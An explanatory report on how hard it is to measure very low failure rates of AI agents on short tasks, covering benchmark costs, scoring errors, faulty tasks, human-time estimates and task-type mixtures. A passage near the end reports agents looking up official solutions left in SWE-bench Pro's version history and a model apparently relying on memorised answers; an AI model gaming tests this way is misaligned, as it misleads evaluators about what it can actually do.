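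Reading time is also a problem on slightly longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25–75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If half the recorded time is overhead, the work itself takes only the other half. On the logistic curve from the ten-hour example, halving the human time of an easy task cuts the predicted failure rate by a factor of about 1.8.

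A tester who only wants to know how often an agent fails a particular kind of request doesn't need to measure how long the tasks take humans. The tester does need those times to compare the result with a failure model, because the models use them to predict failure rates.

### Costs that grow with the number of runs

Running an agent is comparatively cheap. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs on nine test suites for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks down the leaderboard's costs by suite. The median cost per task was $0.18 for competitive programming, $0.44 for airline customer service and $3.26 for repairing real software. Software repair costs ranged from $0.08 to $32 per task, depending on the AI system and the scaffold.

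These figures cover only the fees for using the AI systems, and they are not always comparable. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) warns that inconsistent accounting can distort comparisons between agents, and it recalculates costs from the leaderboard's records using a standard way of counting tokens.

One-minute tasks should be near the bottom of this range. Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost. If the same is true of one-minute tasks, most successful runs would cost less than 24 cents.

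Checking the outcomes can cost more than the runs. Kwa and colleagues had people score agents' solutions to real problems in METR's own code. Contractors took an average of 8 minutes per run, while the code's maintainers took 3.5 minutes and agreed with each other much more often. At $143.61 an hour, 3.5 minutes costs about $8.40. An automatic scorer avoids most of this expense, but METR still has people review runs in which the agent may have cheated. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day in theory, but an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks because of software failures, broken tasks and these reviews.

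### How little each pass reveals

An agent with a 0.1% failure rate on easy tasks passes 999 of every 1,000 on average. Those passes are weak evidence of how capable it is, because a somewhat better or worse agent would also have passed nearly all of them.

Item response theory makes this precise. Suppose the log odds of success equal the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty, and let p be the probability of success. A small increase in ability, δ, raises p by about p(1 − p)δ. The result of a single run has a variance of p(1 − p). The Fisher information, which measures how precisely a result can locate the agent's ability, is the square of the sensitivity divided by the variance:

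(p(1 − p))² / (p(1 − p)) = p(1 − p)

This is largest when p is 50% and shrinks towards zero as success becomes certain.

| Success rate | Information per task, p(1 − p) | Tasks needed to match one task at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 3 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 25 |
| 99.9% | 0.000999 | 250 |
| 99.99% | 0.00009999 | 2,500 |

Ndzomga uses this formula to argue that testers should run new agents only on tasks that earlier agents passed 30–70% of the time. This reduced the number of tasks by 44–70% and largely preserved the ranking of agents. The advice is sensible for a leaderboard, but it discards the tasks that almost every agent passes, which are needed to measure very small failure rates.

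The formula also assumes that the logistic curve is correct. It measures how much a result reveals about an agent's position on the curve, and leaves out any evidence that the curve has the wrong shape for easy tasks. A thousand one-minute tasks may therefore be almost useless for ranking two agents but still be enough to distinguish a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 1.5%.

### Why designers build hard tasks

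Most test designers want to know how capable the best agents are, so they spend their money on tasks where p(1 − p) is large. METR has a particular reason to do so, because AI developers use measurements of dangerous capabilities to decide what safeguards they need.

Even the SWAA tasks were originally hard for weak systems. METR created them to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3, which scored zero on longer tasks or could not attempt them. GPT-2 passed 40% of them and GPT-3 passed 65%. By 2024, leading systems were passing 98–100%, and the SWAA tasks had largely served their purpose.

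METR has since concentrated on long tasks, saying that its priority is to measure very strong AI systems. Its January 2026 revision more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more but added no SWAA tasks, and its November update added even longer tasks. Even measuring very strong systems is difficult because agents improve so quickly. METR and Epoch AI built a set of long programming tasks called MirrorCode, and agents seem to have partly mastered it while it was still in development.

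Outside critics have also urged METR to add more long tasks to its suite. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the suite's 82 tasks of up to four minutes, and the critics argued that these results added almost nothing to the estimate of its 50% horizon. They were right that new long tasks would help most in estimating a 50% horizon.

This leaves a gap in task lengths where the failure models most need testing. Kwa and colleagues aimed for SWAA tasks of 2 to 15 seconds, while most HCAST tasks take longer than four minutes. They acknowledged that the lack of tasks in between limits what METR can measure in that range. In the ten-hour example, the 99% horizon is 31 seconds under the Weibull model and 2.4 minutes under the logistic model, and both are in the gap. If all 66 SWAA tasks are among the 82 short ones, only about 16 tasks are left to cover 30 seconds to four minutes.

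### An estimate for 3,000 easy tasks

The table shows the estimated cost of making 3,000 distinct one-minute tasks and testing one agent once on each, with skilled labour at $150 an hour. The checking time is the 3.5 minutes that METR's code maintainers needed, and the cost of a run is close to the leaderboard's median for customer service. The hours for design, building and timing are guesses.

| Item | Assumption | Hours | Cost | Grows with |
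|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing and writing | 1 hour per task | 3,000 | $450,000 | Tasks |
| Environment and scorer | 1 hour per task | 3,000 | $450,000 | Tasks |
| Timing people | 3 people, 5 minutes each | 750 | $112,500 | Tasks |
| Running the agent | $0.50 per run | – | $1,500 | Runs |
| Checking outcomes | 3.5 minutes per run | 175 | $26,250 | Runs |
| **Total** | | **6,925** | **$1,040,250** | |

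Making and testing the 3,000 tasks takes nearly 7,000 hours, or about three and a half years of full-time work, even though a person could do them all in 50 hours. About 97% of the cost grows with the number of tasks. Once the tasks are ready, testing another agent costs less than $28,000.

The total cost depends mostly on how long it takes to design and build a task. It falls to about $365,000 if each of those two steps takes 15 minutes, and rises to $3.7 million if each takes four hours. The cost per task would probably also rise as the suite grew, because the designers would use up the obvious ideas first.

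An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% would fail about three of the 3,000 tasks, so each observed failure would cost the tester roughly $350,000. Repeating every task ten times would add only $13,500 in running costs, but checking the extra runs by hand would cost another $236,000. The tester could save most of that $236,000 by checking only the recorded failures, but might miss failures that the scorer had recorded as passes.

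### Cheaper sources of easy tasks

Since design and building make up most of the estimate, the obvious savings come from getting tasks in some other way.

A tester can write a template, which is a task with blanks for names, numbers or files, and let a program fill in the blanks. Suppose the tester spends ten hours on each of 60 templates and generates 50 tasks from each. Designing and building the 3,000 tasks costs $90,000, compared with $900,000 if each were made separately. But if failures within a template have a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 tasks carry only as much information as about 280 independent ones. That is $324 per independent task, slightly more than the $300 for making one separately. With a correlation of 0.02, the cost falls to about $59. Templates therefore save much money only if tasks from the same template fail nearly independently, which is hard to establish when there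 are hardly any failures.

An AI system can cheaply write thousands of short tasks, with scorers. If a person spent 15 minutes checking each one, the total in the table would fall to roughly $250,000, plus the AI system's fees. The saving depends on that check being enough, and recent results are not encouraging. Kalelioğlu (2026), in *Agentic IT*, asked 16 AI systems to build test suites for two skills, writing database queries and using software tools. None of the 32 suites met every criterion, and the best system earned 75% of the available points on average. No system showed that its scorer both rejected a blank answer and accepted a correct one. The criteria were Kalelioğlu's own, so the exact scores may not mean much, but those two checks are basic. If an agent fails 0.1% of tasks, a few bad scorers could outnumber its real failures.

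Even with careful checking, an AI system is likely to write typical tasks and leave out the odd ones that cause rare failures. If the agent under test runs on the same AI system, both may also misread an instruction in the same way. The answer key would then contain the agent's mistake, and the scorer would record a pass.

GSM8K, an existing set published in 2021, contains about 8,500 school maths problems with answers. That is more than the 2,995-task minimum for a failure rate of 0.1%, and nobody has to pay to design the problems again. Kwa has acknowledged that the SWAA tasks are of lower quality than GSM8K. METR wrote them because GSM8K tests skills that do not apply directly to software engineering, whereas SWAA tasks such as choosing a file or completing a line of code are part of the longer jobs in METR's suite.

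GSM8K also lacks measured human times, so a tester who wanted to compare the results with a failure model would still have to pay to time people on the problems. Because the questions have been public for years, an AI system may have seen the answers in training, which would make its failure rate look too low. METR keeps most of its own tasks private to avoid this. The problems also need only a written answer, so they don't test for agent mistakes such as opening the wrong file or running a command in the wrong folder.

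A company can often test an agent on work its staff have already done. If it receives 1,000 refund requests a day, it has 3,000 after three days, and its records may show how staff handled them. It pays almost nothing to design the tasks, and they come from the same population of requests it wants the agent to handle. It still needs a safe copy of its refund system for the agent to use, and someone has to check that the recorded decisions were right. The company may be unable to share the requests because they contain customers' private details, so other testers could not easily reuse them.

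## How do broken tasks and scoring errors limit the measurement?

If a test wrongly records 0.5% of an agent's passes as failures, an agent that never fails will seem to fail one task in 200. Distinguishing a true failure rate of 0.01% from one of 0.1% then takes about 41,000 independent tasks instead of 3,000, and that assumes the tester knows exactly how often the scoring is wrong. Auditors have found faults in far more than 0.5% of the tasks in several well-known test suites.

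### From the true rate to the observed rate

Let p be the agent's true failure rate, a the share of its passes that the scorer records as failures, and b the share of its failures that the scorer records as passes. The observed failure rate is then

q = a(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = a + (1 − a − b)p

On easy tasks almost every run is a pass, so even a small a, the chance of scoring a pass as a failure, can easily produce more wrong failures than real ones. Wrong passes affect the measured failure rate less. If b, the chance of scoring a failure as a pass, is 10%, wrong passes lower a true failure rate of 0.1% to a measured 0.09%.

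The table shows the effect of wrong failures alone on the one-sample test described earlier. Task counts are rounded.

| Passes recorded as failures (a) | True rate of 0.01% appears as | True rate of 0.1% appears as | Tasks needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.20% | 11,000 |
| 0.5% | 0.51% | 0.60% | 41,000 |
| 1% | 1.01% | 1.10% | 80,000 |

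The gap between the two observed rates stays at about 0.09 percentage points. But as a rises, both the number of recorded failures and the chance variation in that number increase, so the tester needs more tasks to detect the same gap.

A tester who knows a and b can recover the true rate as (q − a)/(1 − a − b), but a small error in a can make the result ten times too high. Suppose the tester believes a is 0.5% when it is really 0.59%. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.01% will appear to fail 0.60% of tasks, and the tester will conclude that its true rate is about 0.1%. Running more tasks doesn't help, because the tester still subtracts the wrong value of a. Measuring a to within half the gap between 0.5% and 0.59% would take about 94,000 passes that the tester already knew to be correct.

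Scoring errors can also make one failure model look like another. In the ten-hour example, if the logistic curve is right and a is 1%, the observed failure rate on one-minute tasks is 1.48% instead of 0.49%, the same rate the Weibull curve predicts. A tester who ran the 533-task test and ignored scoring errors would wrongly reject the logistic curve about 80% of the time.

METR tried adding a 0.5% failure floor to its logistic curve, and this is the same formula with a = 0.5% and b = 0. If an agent's failure rate stops falling as tasks get shorter, you can't tell from the shape of the curve whether the remaining failures are occasional mistakes by the agent or scoring errors.

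In the METR note that called for 300 tasks per time bucket, Kwa warned that if faults in a task suite cap scores at 98%, every agent would have a 99% horizon of zero. If 2% of the tasks at every length are impossible, no agent can score above 98% at any length. This applies when the tester reads the horizon directly from the success rate in each bucket. A fitted logistic curve always reaches 99% somewhere, so it would give a horizon above zero, but failures on the impossible tasks would flatten the curve and make the horizon much too short.

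### How common are faulty tasks?

METR revised 53 tasks in January 2026, giving 40 a new definition and the other 13 only a new human time. Counting the 15 it removed, METR dropped or redefined 55 of the original 170 tasks, almost a third. The usual reasons were a confusing description, an error in the scoring code, or an easy way for an agent to pass without doing the task as intended. The share of wrong results was probably well below a third, because an agent can still pass a confusingly worded task. But even one bad task in a thousand is too many when measuring a failure rate of 0.1%, because it could add as many failures as the agent's own mistakes.

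Older tests with short questions give a better idea of how faults affect easy tasks. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked samples from 15 tests that many developers regarded as solved. They gave each question to several AI systems and inspected by hand any that at least one system got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete questions. The table shows the average number of failures among 24 AI systems on three of the tests.

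| Test | Questions before and after | Average failures before and after | Share of failures due to faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple school maths) | 300, 273 | 18.8, 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (harder school maths) | 300, 274 | 10.1, 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200, 195 | 16.6, 15.0 | 10% |

About 9% of the questions sampled from GSM8K, the ready-made source of easy tasks discussed above, had to be removed. Two sets of computer-generated logic puzzles contained no bad questions, which is a point in favour of templates.

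The remaining failures were real mistakes by the systems. OpenAI's o1, the best system overall, still failed 2 of the 274 GSM8K questions and 5 of the 195 Winograd ones. Most of the systems failed a Winograd question in which someone stirs coffee with a pen and it gets full of ink, and the system has to say whether "it" is the pen or the coffee. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division that came out exactly, so it answered that a school trip needed 738 buses instead of 737. When Vendrow and colleagues wrote more problems of this kind with prime numbers as answers, it made the same mistake 20% of the time. A tester who assumed that the last few failures came from bad questions would not have found this problem.

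Expert screening can also miss broken tasks. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified by having three engineers review each of 1,699 programming problems and keeping 500. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 system had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or 16% of the full set of 500. Most often, the tests required a detail that the instructions left out. For one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation that the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

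OpenAI recommended a newer suite, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the suite's 731 public tasks were broken.

Agent tasks have more parts than exam questions, and each part can go wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compiled a checklist and applied it to ten popular suites. Seven had flawed tasks, with problems such as shortcuts or impossible demands, and seven had scoring that did not reliably indicate success. Some faults develop after a suite is published. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser had stopped working because the websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

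Few auditors have measured both kinds of scoring error on the same runs. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the start-up Datacurve did so for 30 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 30 from its own suite, DeepSWE, using an AI system as the judge. On SWE-bench Pro, the scorer accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The figures for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve has a commercial interest in the comparison. The two SWE-bench Pro figures add up to the overall error rate of about a third that VentureBeat reports, so they are probably shares of all runs. If so, the scorer accepted more than 8.5% of the wrong solutions and rejected more than 24% of the correct ones. Even if a scorer rejected only 1.1% of correct solutions, distinguishing a failure rate of 0.01% from one of 0.1% would take nearly 90,000 tasks.

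Even simple tasks can be faulty, though a one-minute task with a single short answer should be easier to score than these long programming tasks. SVAMP questions are about as simple as tasks get, and a tenth of those in the sample were faulty.

### Checking failures is easier than checking passes

Agents fail few easy tasks, so a person can read every recorded failure. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 easy tasks and fails 20 of them, a rate of 0.2%. If the scorer records 0.5% of passes as failures and misses a quarter of the real failures, it will report 65 failures, of which 15 are real and 50 are passes scored incorrectly. A reviewer could read all 65 in an afternoon and remove the 50 errors.

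The corrected rate is 0.15%, which is too low because the other five failures are still recorded as passes. In general, a perfect review of the failures removes a from the formula and leaves (1 − b)p, which can't exceed the true rate. The review gives no information about b. Reviewers who look for excuses for the agent may lower the rate further, because they can call a task unfair when the agent fails it but have no reason to judge the task when the agent passes. Removing every ambiguous task also changes what is measured, since the company's customers will still send ambiguous refund requests.

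To estimate b, the tester has to review a sample of the 9,935 recorded passes, and because wrong passes are rare, as failures are, the sample has to be large. A random sample of 500 has a 77% chance of containing none of the five wrong passes. If the reviewer finds none in that sample, the recorded passes could still include as many as 57 failures, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from 0.15% to about 0.7%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, the reviewer would have to read nearly 4,500 passes, which would take about 260 hours at the pace of METR's code maintainers.

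The reviewers would also make mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues compared their corrections with an earlier expert review of the same 100 maths questions. The two disagreed on one question, where an expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. If reviewers wrongly rejected 1% of 4,500 passes, they would raise 45 false alarms while finding about two real failures. A second person would therefore need to check every pass the first reviewer rejected.

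Many audits concentrate on failures. OpenAI chose its 138 problems because o3 often failed them, so the audit could not show how many of the other 362 had tests that were too lenient. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that they would have missed any question on which every system agreed with a wrong answer key. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR instead asked the software's maintainers to review only the solutions that had passed the automatic tests, and counted the rest as failures. Counting them this way can only raise the failure rate, and OpenAI's audit suggests that some of the solutions that failed the tests were correct.

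Auditors who also look for lenient tests find many. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which wrong solutions passed the tests on 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified problems. A post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes an audit of 100 random tasks in which leniency was among the most common faults. One task is to add a way to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address, so an agent that ignored the request could pass. Another task's tests require the code to keep an old bug, so they fail any agent that follows the instructions and pass one that repeats the bug.

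The number of lenient tests found also depends on the reviewer. When OpenAI reviewed SWE-bench Pro, human engineers chose lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for a process that relied mostly on AI agents.

Wrong passes don't necessarily cancel out in a comparison of two agents. SWE-bench Pro left the official solutions in the version history, where an agent could look them up. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did this in more than 12% of the runs that Datacurve reviewed, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. An agent may also remember a solution from training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone. In at least one case, GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to the later version of the software that contained the answer.

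Two simple checks can find the cruder faults before any agent is tested. The tester can submit a known correct solution to every task, which exposes scorers that reject good work, and then submit nothing, which exposes scorers that accept anything. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a suite of customer-service tasks. Those tasks were impossible by design, such as changing a ticket that the rules did not allow anyone to change, and the scorer checked only that the booking records were unaltered. Neither check would catch a scorer that accepts a plausible but slightly wrong answer, the kind of failure a good agent is most likely to produce on an easy task.

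Checking the tasks that every agent fails also helps. Agents usually fail a broken task on every run, so repeated runs make it easy to spot. Zhu and colleagues suggest treating consistent failure on an easy task as a sign that the task may be impossible. Such failure doesn't prove that a task is broken, since most AI systems also failed the question about the pen and the coffee, which had nothing wrong with it.

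### Errors in human time

A task can be sound and correctly scored but have the wrong recorded time for a human to complete it. This doesn't affect the failure rate on a given set of tasks, but it makes it harder to see how failure depends on task length, which the failure models are meant to describe. METR estimates that 80% of single measured times are within about a factor of three of the true length, compared with a factor of four for expert estimates.

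Errors in task-length labels raise the measured failure rate on short tasks even when they are equally large in both directions. On the logistic curve from the ten-hour example, a task that takes four minutes fails about 3.2 times as often as a one-minute task, and one that takes 15 seconds fails about 0.32 times as often. If a tester labels both as one-minute tasks, their average failure rate is 1.7 times the rate for a true one-minute task. With errors as large as those METR found in expert estimates, the observed failure rate on tasks labeled as one minute would be about 0.7% instead of 0.49%. It would be 0.6% if each label came from one measured time and 0.52% if it came from the geometric mean of three.

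The errors also flatten the slope. If V is the variance of the true log times in the suite and s² is the variance of the errors in them, then roughly

observed slope = true slope × V / (V + s²)

METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in human time, so V is large. With one measured time per task, the observed slope would fall by only about 8%. In a suite of tasks between one and ten minutes long, it would fall much more, to about 0.42 times its true value. An agent with a constant hazard rate, and so a true slope of 1 on easy tasks, would seem to have a slope of 0.42, even shallower than the 0.6 of the Weibull curve. Timing three people on each task would raise the observed slope to about 0.7. Including a wider range of task lengths would also reduce the error.

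METR tried to correct its horizons for these errors with a method called simulation and extrapolation. It added more random error to the human times, refitted the curve to 200 altered datasets at each level of error, and measured how the horizon changed as the error grew. It then extended that trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no errors. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain and can't rule out a reduction in the 50% horizon of anywhere from 0 to 60%. It treated the human times of the SWAA tasks as exact, because it had measured them differently and they barely affected the horizons it was studying. The effect of timing errors on the very shortest tasks is therefore still unmeasured.

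## Do results on easy tasks carry over to other types of task?

A low failure rate on one type of easy task is weak evidence about another type, unless the agent fails both for the same reasons. METR has found time horizons up to 100 times shorter for one type of work than for another. A tester who wants to make a separate claim about each of ten types therefore needs at least ten times as many tasks as for one type.

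Hamilton, who gave the estimate of 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, also argued that short and long tasks differ in kind, so failures on short tasks may reveal little about failures on long ones. The failures that Kwa and colleagues examined support his argument. They read 32 failed runs by an agent using OpenAI's o1 and attributed half to the agent giving up too early, often before it had looked at all the code or information it needed. An agent can hardly make that mistake on a question that takes one step to answer.

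### Length and type in METR's suite

METR's current suite has 66 SWAA tasks, 157 HCAST tasks and five RE-Bench tasks. The three sources differ in much more than length.

| | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | 1–30 seconds | 1 minute to 30 hours | 8 hours |
| Work | Pick an option, complete a word of code or do a sum | Varied software, security and reasoning tasks | Improve a program or AI system as far as possible |
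| What the AI system does | Answers a prompt | Runs commands and code | Runs commands and code |
| Source of human time | METR employees, timed on the question alone | Mostly contractors, timed on the whole task | Fixed at 8 hours |

The easiest tasks are the only ones that involve no real agent work, so they can't reveal mistakes in using tools, just as the GSM8K problems can't. METR dropped five of its first 71 SWAA questions because more than one person had failed them. This was a sensible way to remove bad questions, but it may also have removed some of the unusual ones that cause rare failures.

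Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates between the SWAA tasks and the HCAST tasks. The two sets differ in how long they take people, but also in the type of work, the tools and how the times were measured, so we can't tell from the data which difference caused the jump.

shash42 (2025) made a related point in *How to game the METR plot*. The time a task takes humans explains 83% of the variation in average success across the original suite (R² = 0.83), but a commenter found that this falls to about half without SWAA. One of SWAA's creators replied that any such figure drops when the range of task lengths is narrower, and that METR had built SWAA partly to widen the range. The commenter also found that the slope hardly changed without SWAA, which supports METR's view that longer tasks are harder for AI. Even so, human time leaves about half of the variation among the longer tasks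 unexplained.

Within a narrow range of task lengths, an effect of task type can also look like an effect of length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks that take one to two hours and none that take two to four hours. The longer group had only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. shash42 suspected that Anthropic had limited cybersecurity training because the skill is dangerous. If so, the agent failed those tasks because of their subject, but the failures appear in the fitted curve as an effect of length.

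### How much do types differ?

In July 2025, METR applied its method to other people's test suites. Horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes. For visual computer use, where an agent operates a desktop or website as a person would, they were 40 to 100 times shorter.

If the agent in the ten-hour example had the same gap, its horizon for computer use would be 6 to 15 minutes. The logistic curve would then give a failure rate of 10–18% on one-minute tasks, compared with 0.49% on software tasks of the same length. The gap may have changed since 2025. METR also had only overall scores for some suites, so it had to assume a slope for them.

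Part of the gap came from inaccurate mouse clicks, which can't happen in text-based tasks. The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to them. Inaccurate clicks can't explain the whole gap, because horizons were also short on WebArena, a suite of website tasks in which agents can read the page's underlying code instead of a picture of it.

A few tasks of one type can also shift the result for a whole suite. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other agents' horizons changed by 5–10%. METR traced the drop almost entirely to RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. Opus 4.6 passed four of them 86–100% of the time, compared with 0–50% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR noted that Opus 4.6 is unusually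 good at optimisation problems in general. An agent with the same average ability but different strengths could have had a much shorter horizon.

The success rates that OpenAI reported in November 2026 varied widely by type of task: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing inference code. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some of these gaps may arise because tasks in some categories take longer than tasks in others.

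Agents can also fail a short task every time. One task in METR's own codebase was to write simple comments in ten Python files. It took the code's maintainers about five minutes, but agents failed it in all 30 runs. A contractor who didn't know the code needed an hour and a half, so whether the task counts as easy depends on whose time the tester uses.

There are signs of other types of task that nobody has identified. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec (2025), of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared METR's results with the success rates predicted by METR's curves. The tasks fell into blocks, and an agent that did better or worse than predicted on one task in a block tended to do the same on the others. Ududec then fitted a model that treats each task as a series of steps, but the blocks remained. The blocks could be task families, broader types or something else.

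### Where length stops predicting difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian found that failure rates changed little between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so extrapolating from moderately easy tasks to very easy ones may be unreliable. In the ten-hour example, the logistic curve predicts that the failure rate falls from 7.6% on 30-minute tasks to 0.9% on 2-minute tasks, but if Nguyen and Fithian's finding applies to that agent, the rate barely falls.

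Nguyen and Fithian don't establish what causes the flat stretch. People may spend much of the extra time reading instructions, which is easy for an AI system, or the two-minute tasks may happen to be of types that agents find hard. The flat stretch made the most difference for AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly coincide with the logistic curve, so it is unclear whether the stretch persists when failure rates are close to 1%.

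In other fields, a task's length may tell us almost nothing about whether a model will succeed. METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions about videos and found no clear link between its success and the length of the relevant footage. On a suite of freelance programming jobs, o1's success had no significant link with the price of the job.

The most relevant case is GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The time people took to answer a question predicted whether weaker AI systems would fail it, but it no longer did once systems answered most questions correctly. METR suggested that errors in the answer key might be responsible. If the same happens on easy agent tasks, the few remaining failures will depend on quirks of individual tasks, and no curve based on the time people take will predict them well.

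### Can a mixture of tasks imitate a falling hazard rate?

Differences between types also affect how to interpret the Weibull model. Hamilton took a κ below 1 to mean that agents overcome problems as they go, and the lower κ for people to mean that people correct their errors better. Agents do sometimes recover, like one described by Kwa and colleagues that botched several edits to a file before successfully rewriting the whole file. But Zhao showed that a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates can also produce a κ below 1.

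Suppose that at every task length, half of the tasks involve clicking on a screen and half involve editing text. Each type has a constant hazard rate, with a half-life of 1 hour for clicking and 100 hours for text. A tester who doesn't know about the two types combines the results.

| Human time | Failure rate, clicking | Failure rate, text | Combined failure rate | Combined hazard rate, per hour |
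|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.1% | 0.01% | 0.58% | 0.35 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 0.7% | 25% | 0.24 |
| 5 hours | 97% | 3.4% | 50% | 0.028 |
| 10 hours | 99.9% | 6.7% | 53% | 0.008 |

Neither type's hazard rate changes, but the combined rate falls about 46-fold over ten hours because by then nearly all the remaining successes are text tasks.

Statisticians have known about this effect for decades. In 1963 Frank Proschan studied air-conditioning failures in a fleet of Boeing 720 aircraft. The failure rate seemed to fall over time when he pooled the data, but each aircraft's record was consistent with a constant rate. In 1979 James Vaupel, Kenneth Manton and Eric Stallard used the term "frailty" for unmeasured differences in people's risk of death. The frailest people tend to die first, so a population's death rate rises more slowly with age than each person's risk does.

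The same effect might explain the low κ for people in METR's data. Kwa and colleagues report that some people lacked the expertise for a task, and that the payment scheme encouraged others to give up early. Combining their attempts with those of qualified, persistent people would lower κ even if nobody was good at correcting errors.

The distinction also affects predictions for easy tasks. A Weibull curve that matches the combined failure rates at 1 hour and 100 hours has a κ of 0.34 and predicts that the agent fails 7.1% of one-minute tasks. The true combined rate is 0.58%, about a twelfth of that. On tasks much shorter than an hour, the failure rate for each type falls in proportion to task length, so the combined rate does too. A mixture of constant hazard rates can follow a Weibull curve down to the shortest tasks only if some tasks have arbitrarily high hazard rates. It is an open question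 whether real one-minute tasks include enough of those.

Several kinds of data could separate the two explanations:

- Repeated runs of the same task. In the example, two runs of a five-hour task have the same result 94% of the time. If all five-hour tasks were equally hard and the hazard rate really fell during each run, two independent runs would agree only half the time. This is the comparison that Zhao made with METR's data.
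- Tasks of one type at many lengths. If κ is close to 1 within each type but well below 1 when the types are combined, the mixture is responsible.
- Checkpoints within long tasks. The tester records when each run goes wrong, and compares early and late hazard rates over many runs of the same task.

Repeated runs can show that tasks differ, but not which types the tasks belong to, so they can't show whether a result on one type will carry over to another. Tasks of one type at many lengths would help, but they are hard to make. A tester can't combine short tasks into a long one because, as METR points out, solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems isn't a 1,000-hour task.

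### Typical tasks and average tasks

A few hard tasks can cause most of the failures, even among tasks of the same length. Moss estimated that a sizeable share of METR's tasks are as hard for AI as typical tasks 22 times as long. In the ten-hour example, the logistic curve gives a 6% failure rate for a one-minute task as hard as a typical 22-minute one. If 10% of one-minute tasks were this hard, they would cause more than half of all failures and roughly double the overall failure rate, from 0.49% to 1.0%.

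This is why Moss's 80% horizon is so much shorter for a random task than for a typical one. At 50% success the two horizons are the same, but at high success rates the easy tasks have almost no room to raise the average.

The size of the gap is disputed. For the most recent agent in the analysis, probably one using Claude Opus 4.5, Thomas Kwa of METR read Moss's 80% horizons as about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for random ones, while METR's own figure was 42 minutes. After Kwa and Barry replied that METR's curve already reflects the variation between tasks, Moss withdrew the claim that METR measures typical tasks, but still argued that METR's method doesn't properly average over hard and easy ones. A company that wants to know how often an agent will fail needs the figure for random tasks, if those tasks come from the same mixture as its own work.

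### How the mix of tasks sets the failure rate

If a share wₖ of tasks is of type k, and the agent fails a fraction pₖ of that type, the overall failure rate is

F = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

An agent's overall success rate can change because its mix of tasks changes, even if the agent stays the same. For example, if an agent succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, raising the share of monitoring from 50% to 70% lifts its overall rate from 52% to 63%. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. But Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports the company's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.

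Rare types of task can matter a lot when failures are few. The company with 1,000 refund requests a day might get three types of request.

| Type of request | Share of requests | Failure rate | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund | 90% | 0.1% | 33% |
| Partial refund | 8% | 1% | 30% |
| Refund in a foreign currency | 2% | 5% | 37% |
| All requests | 100% | 0.27% | 100% |

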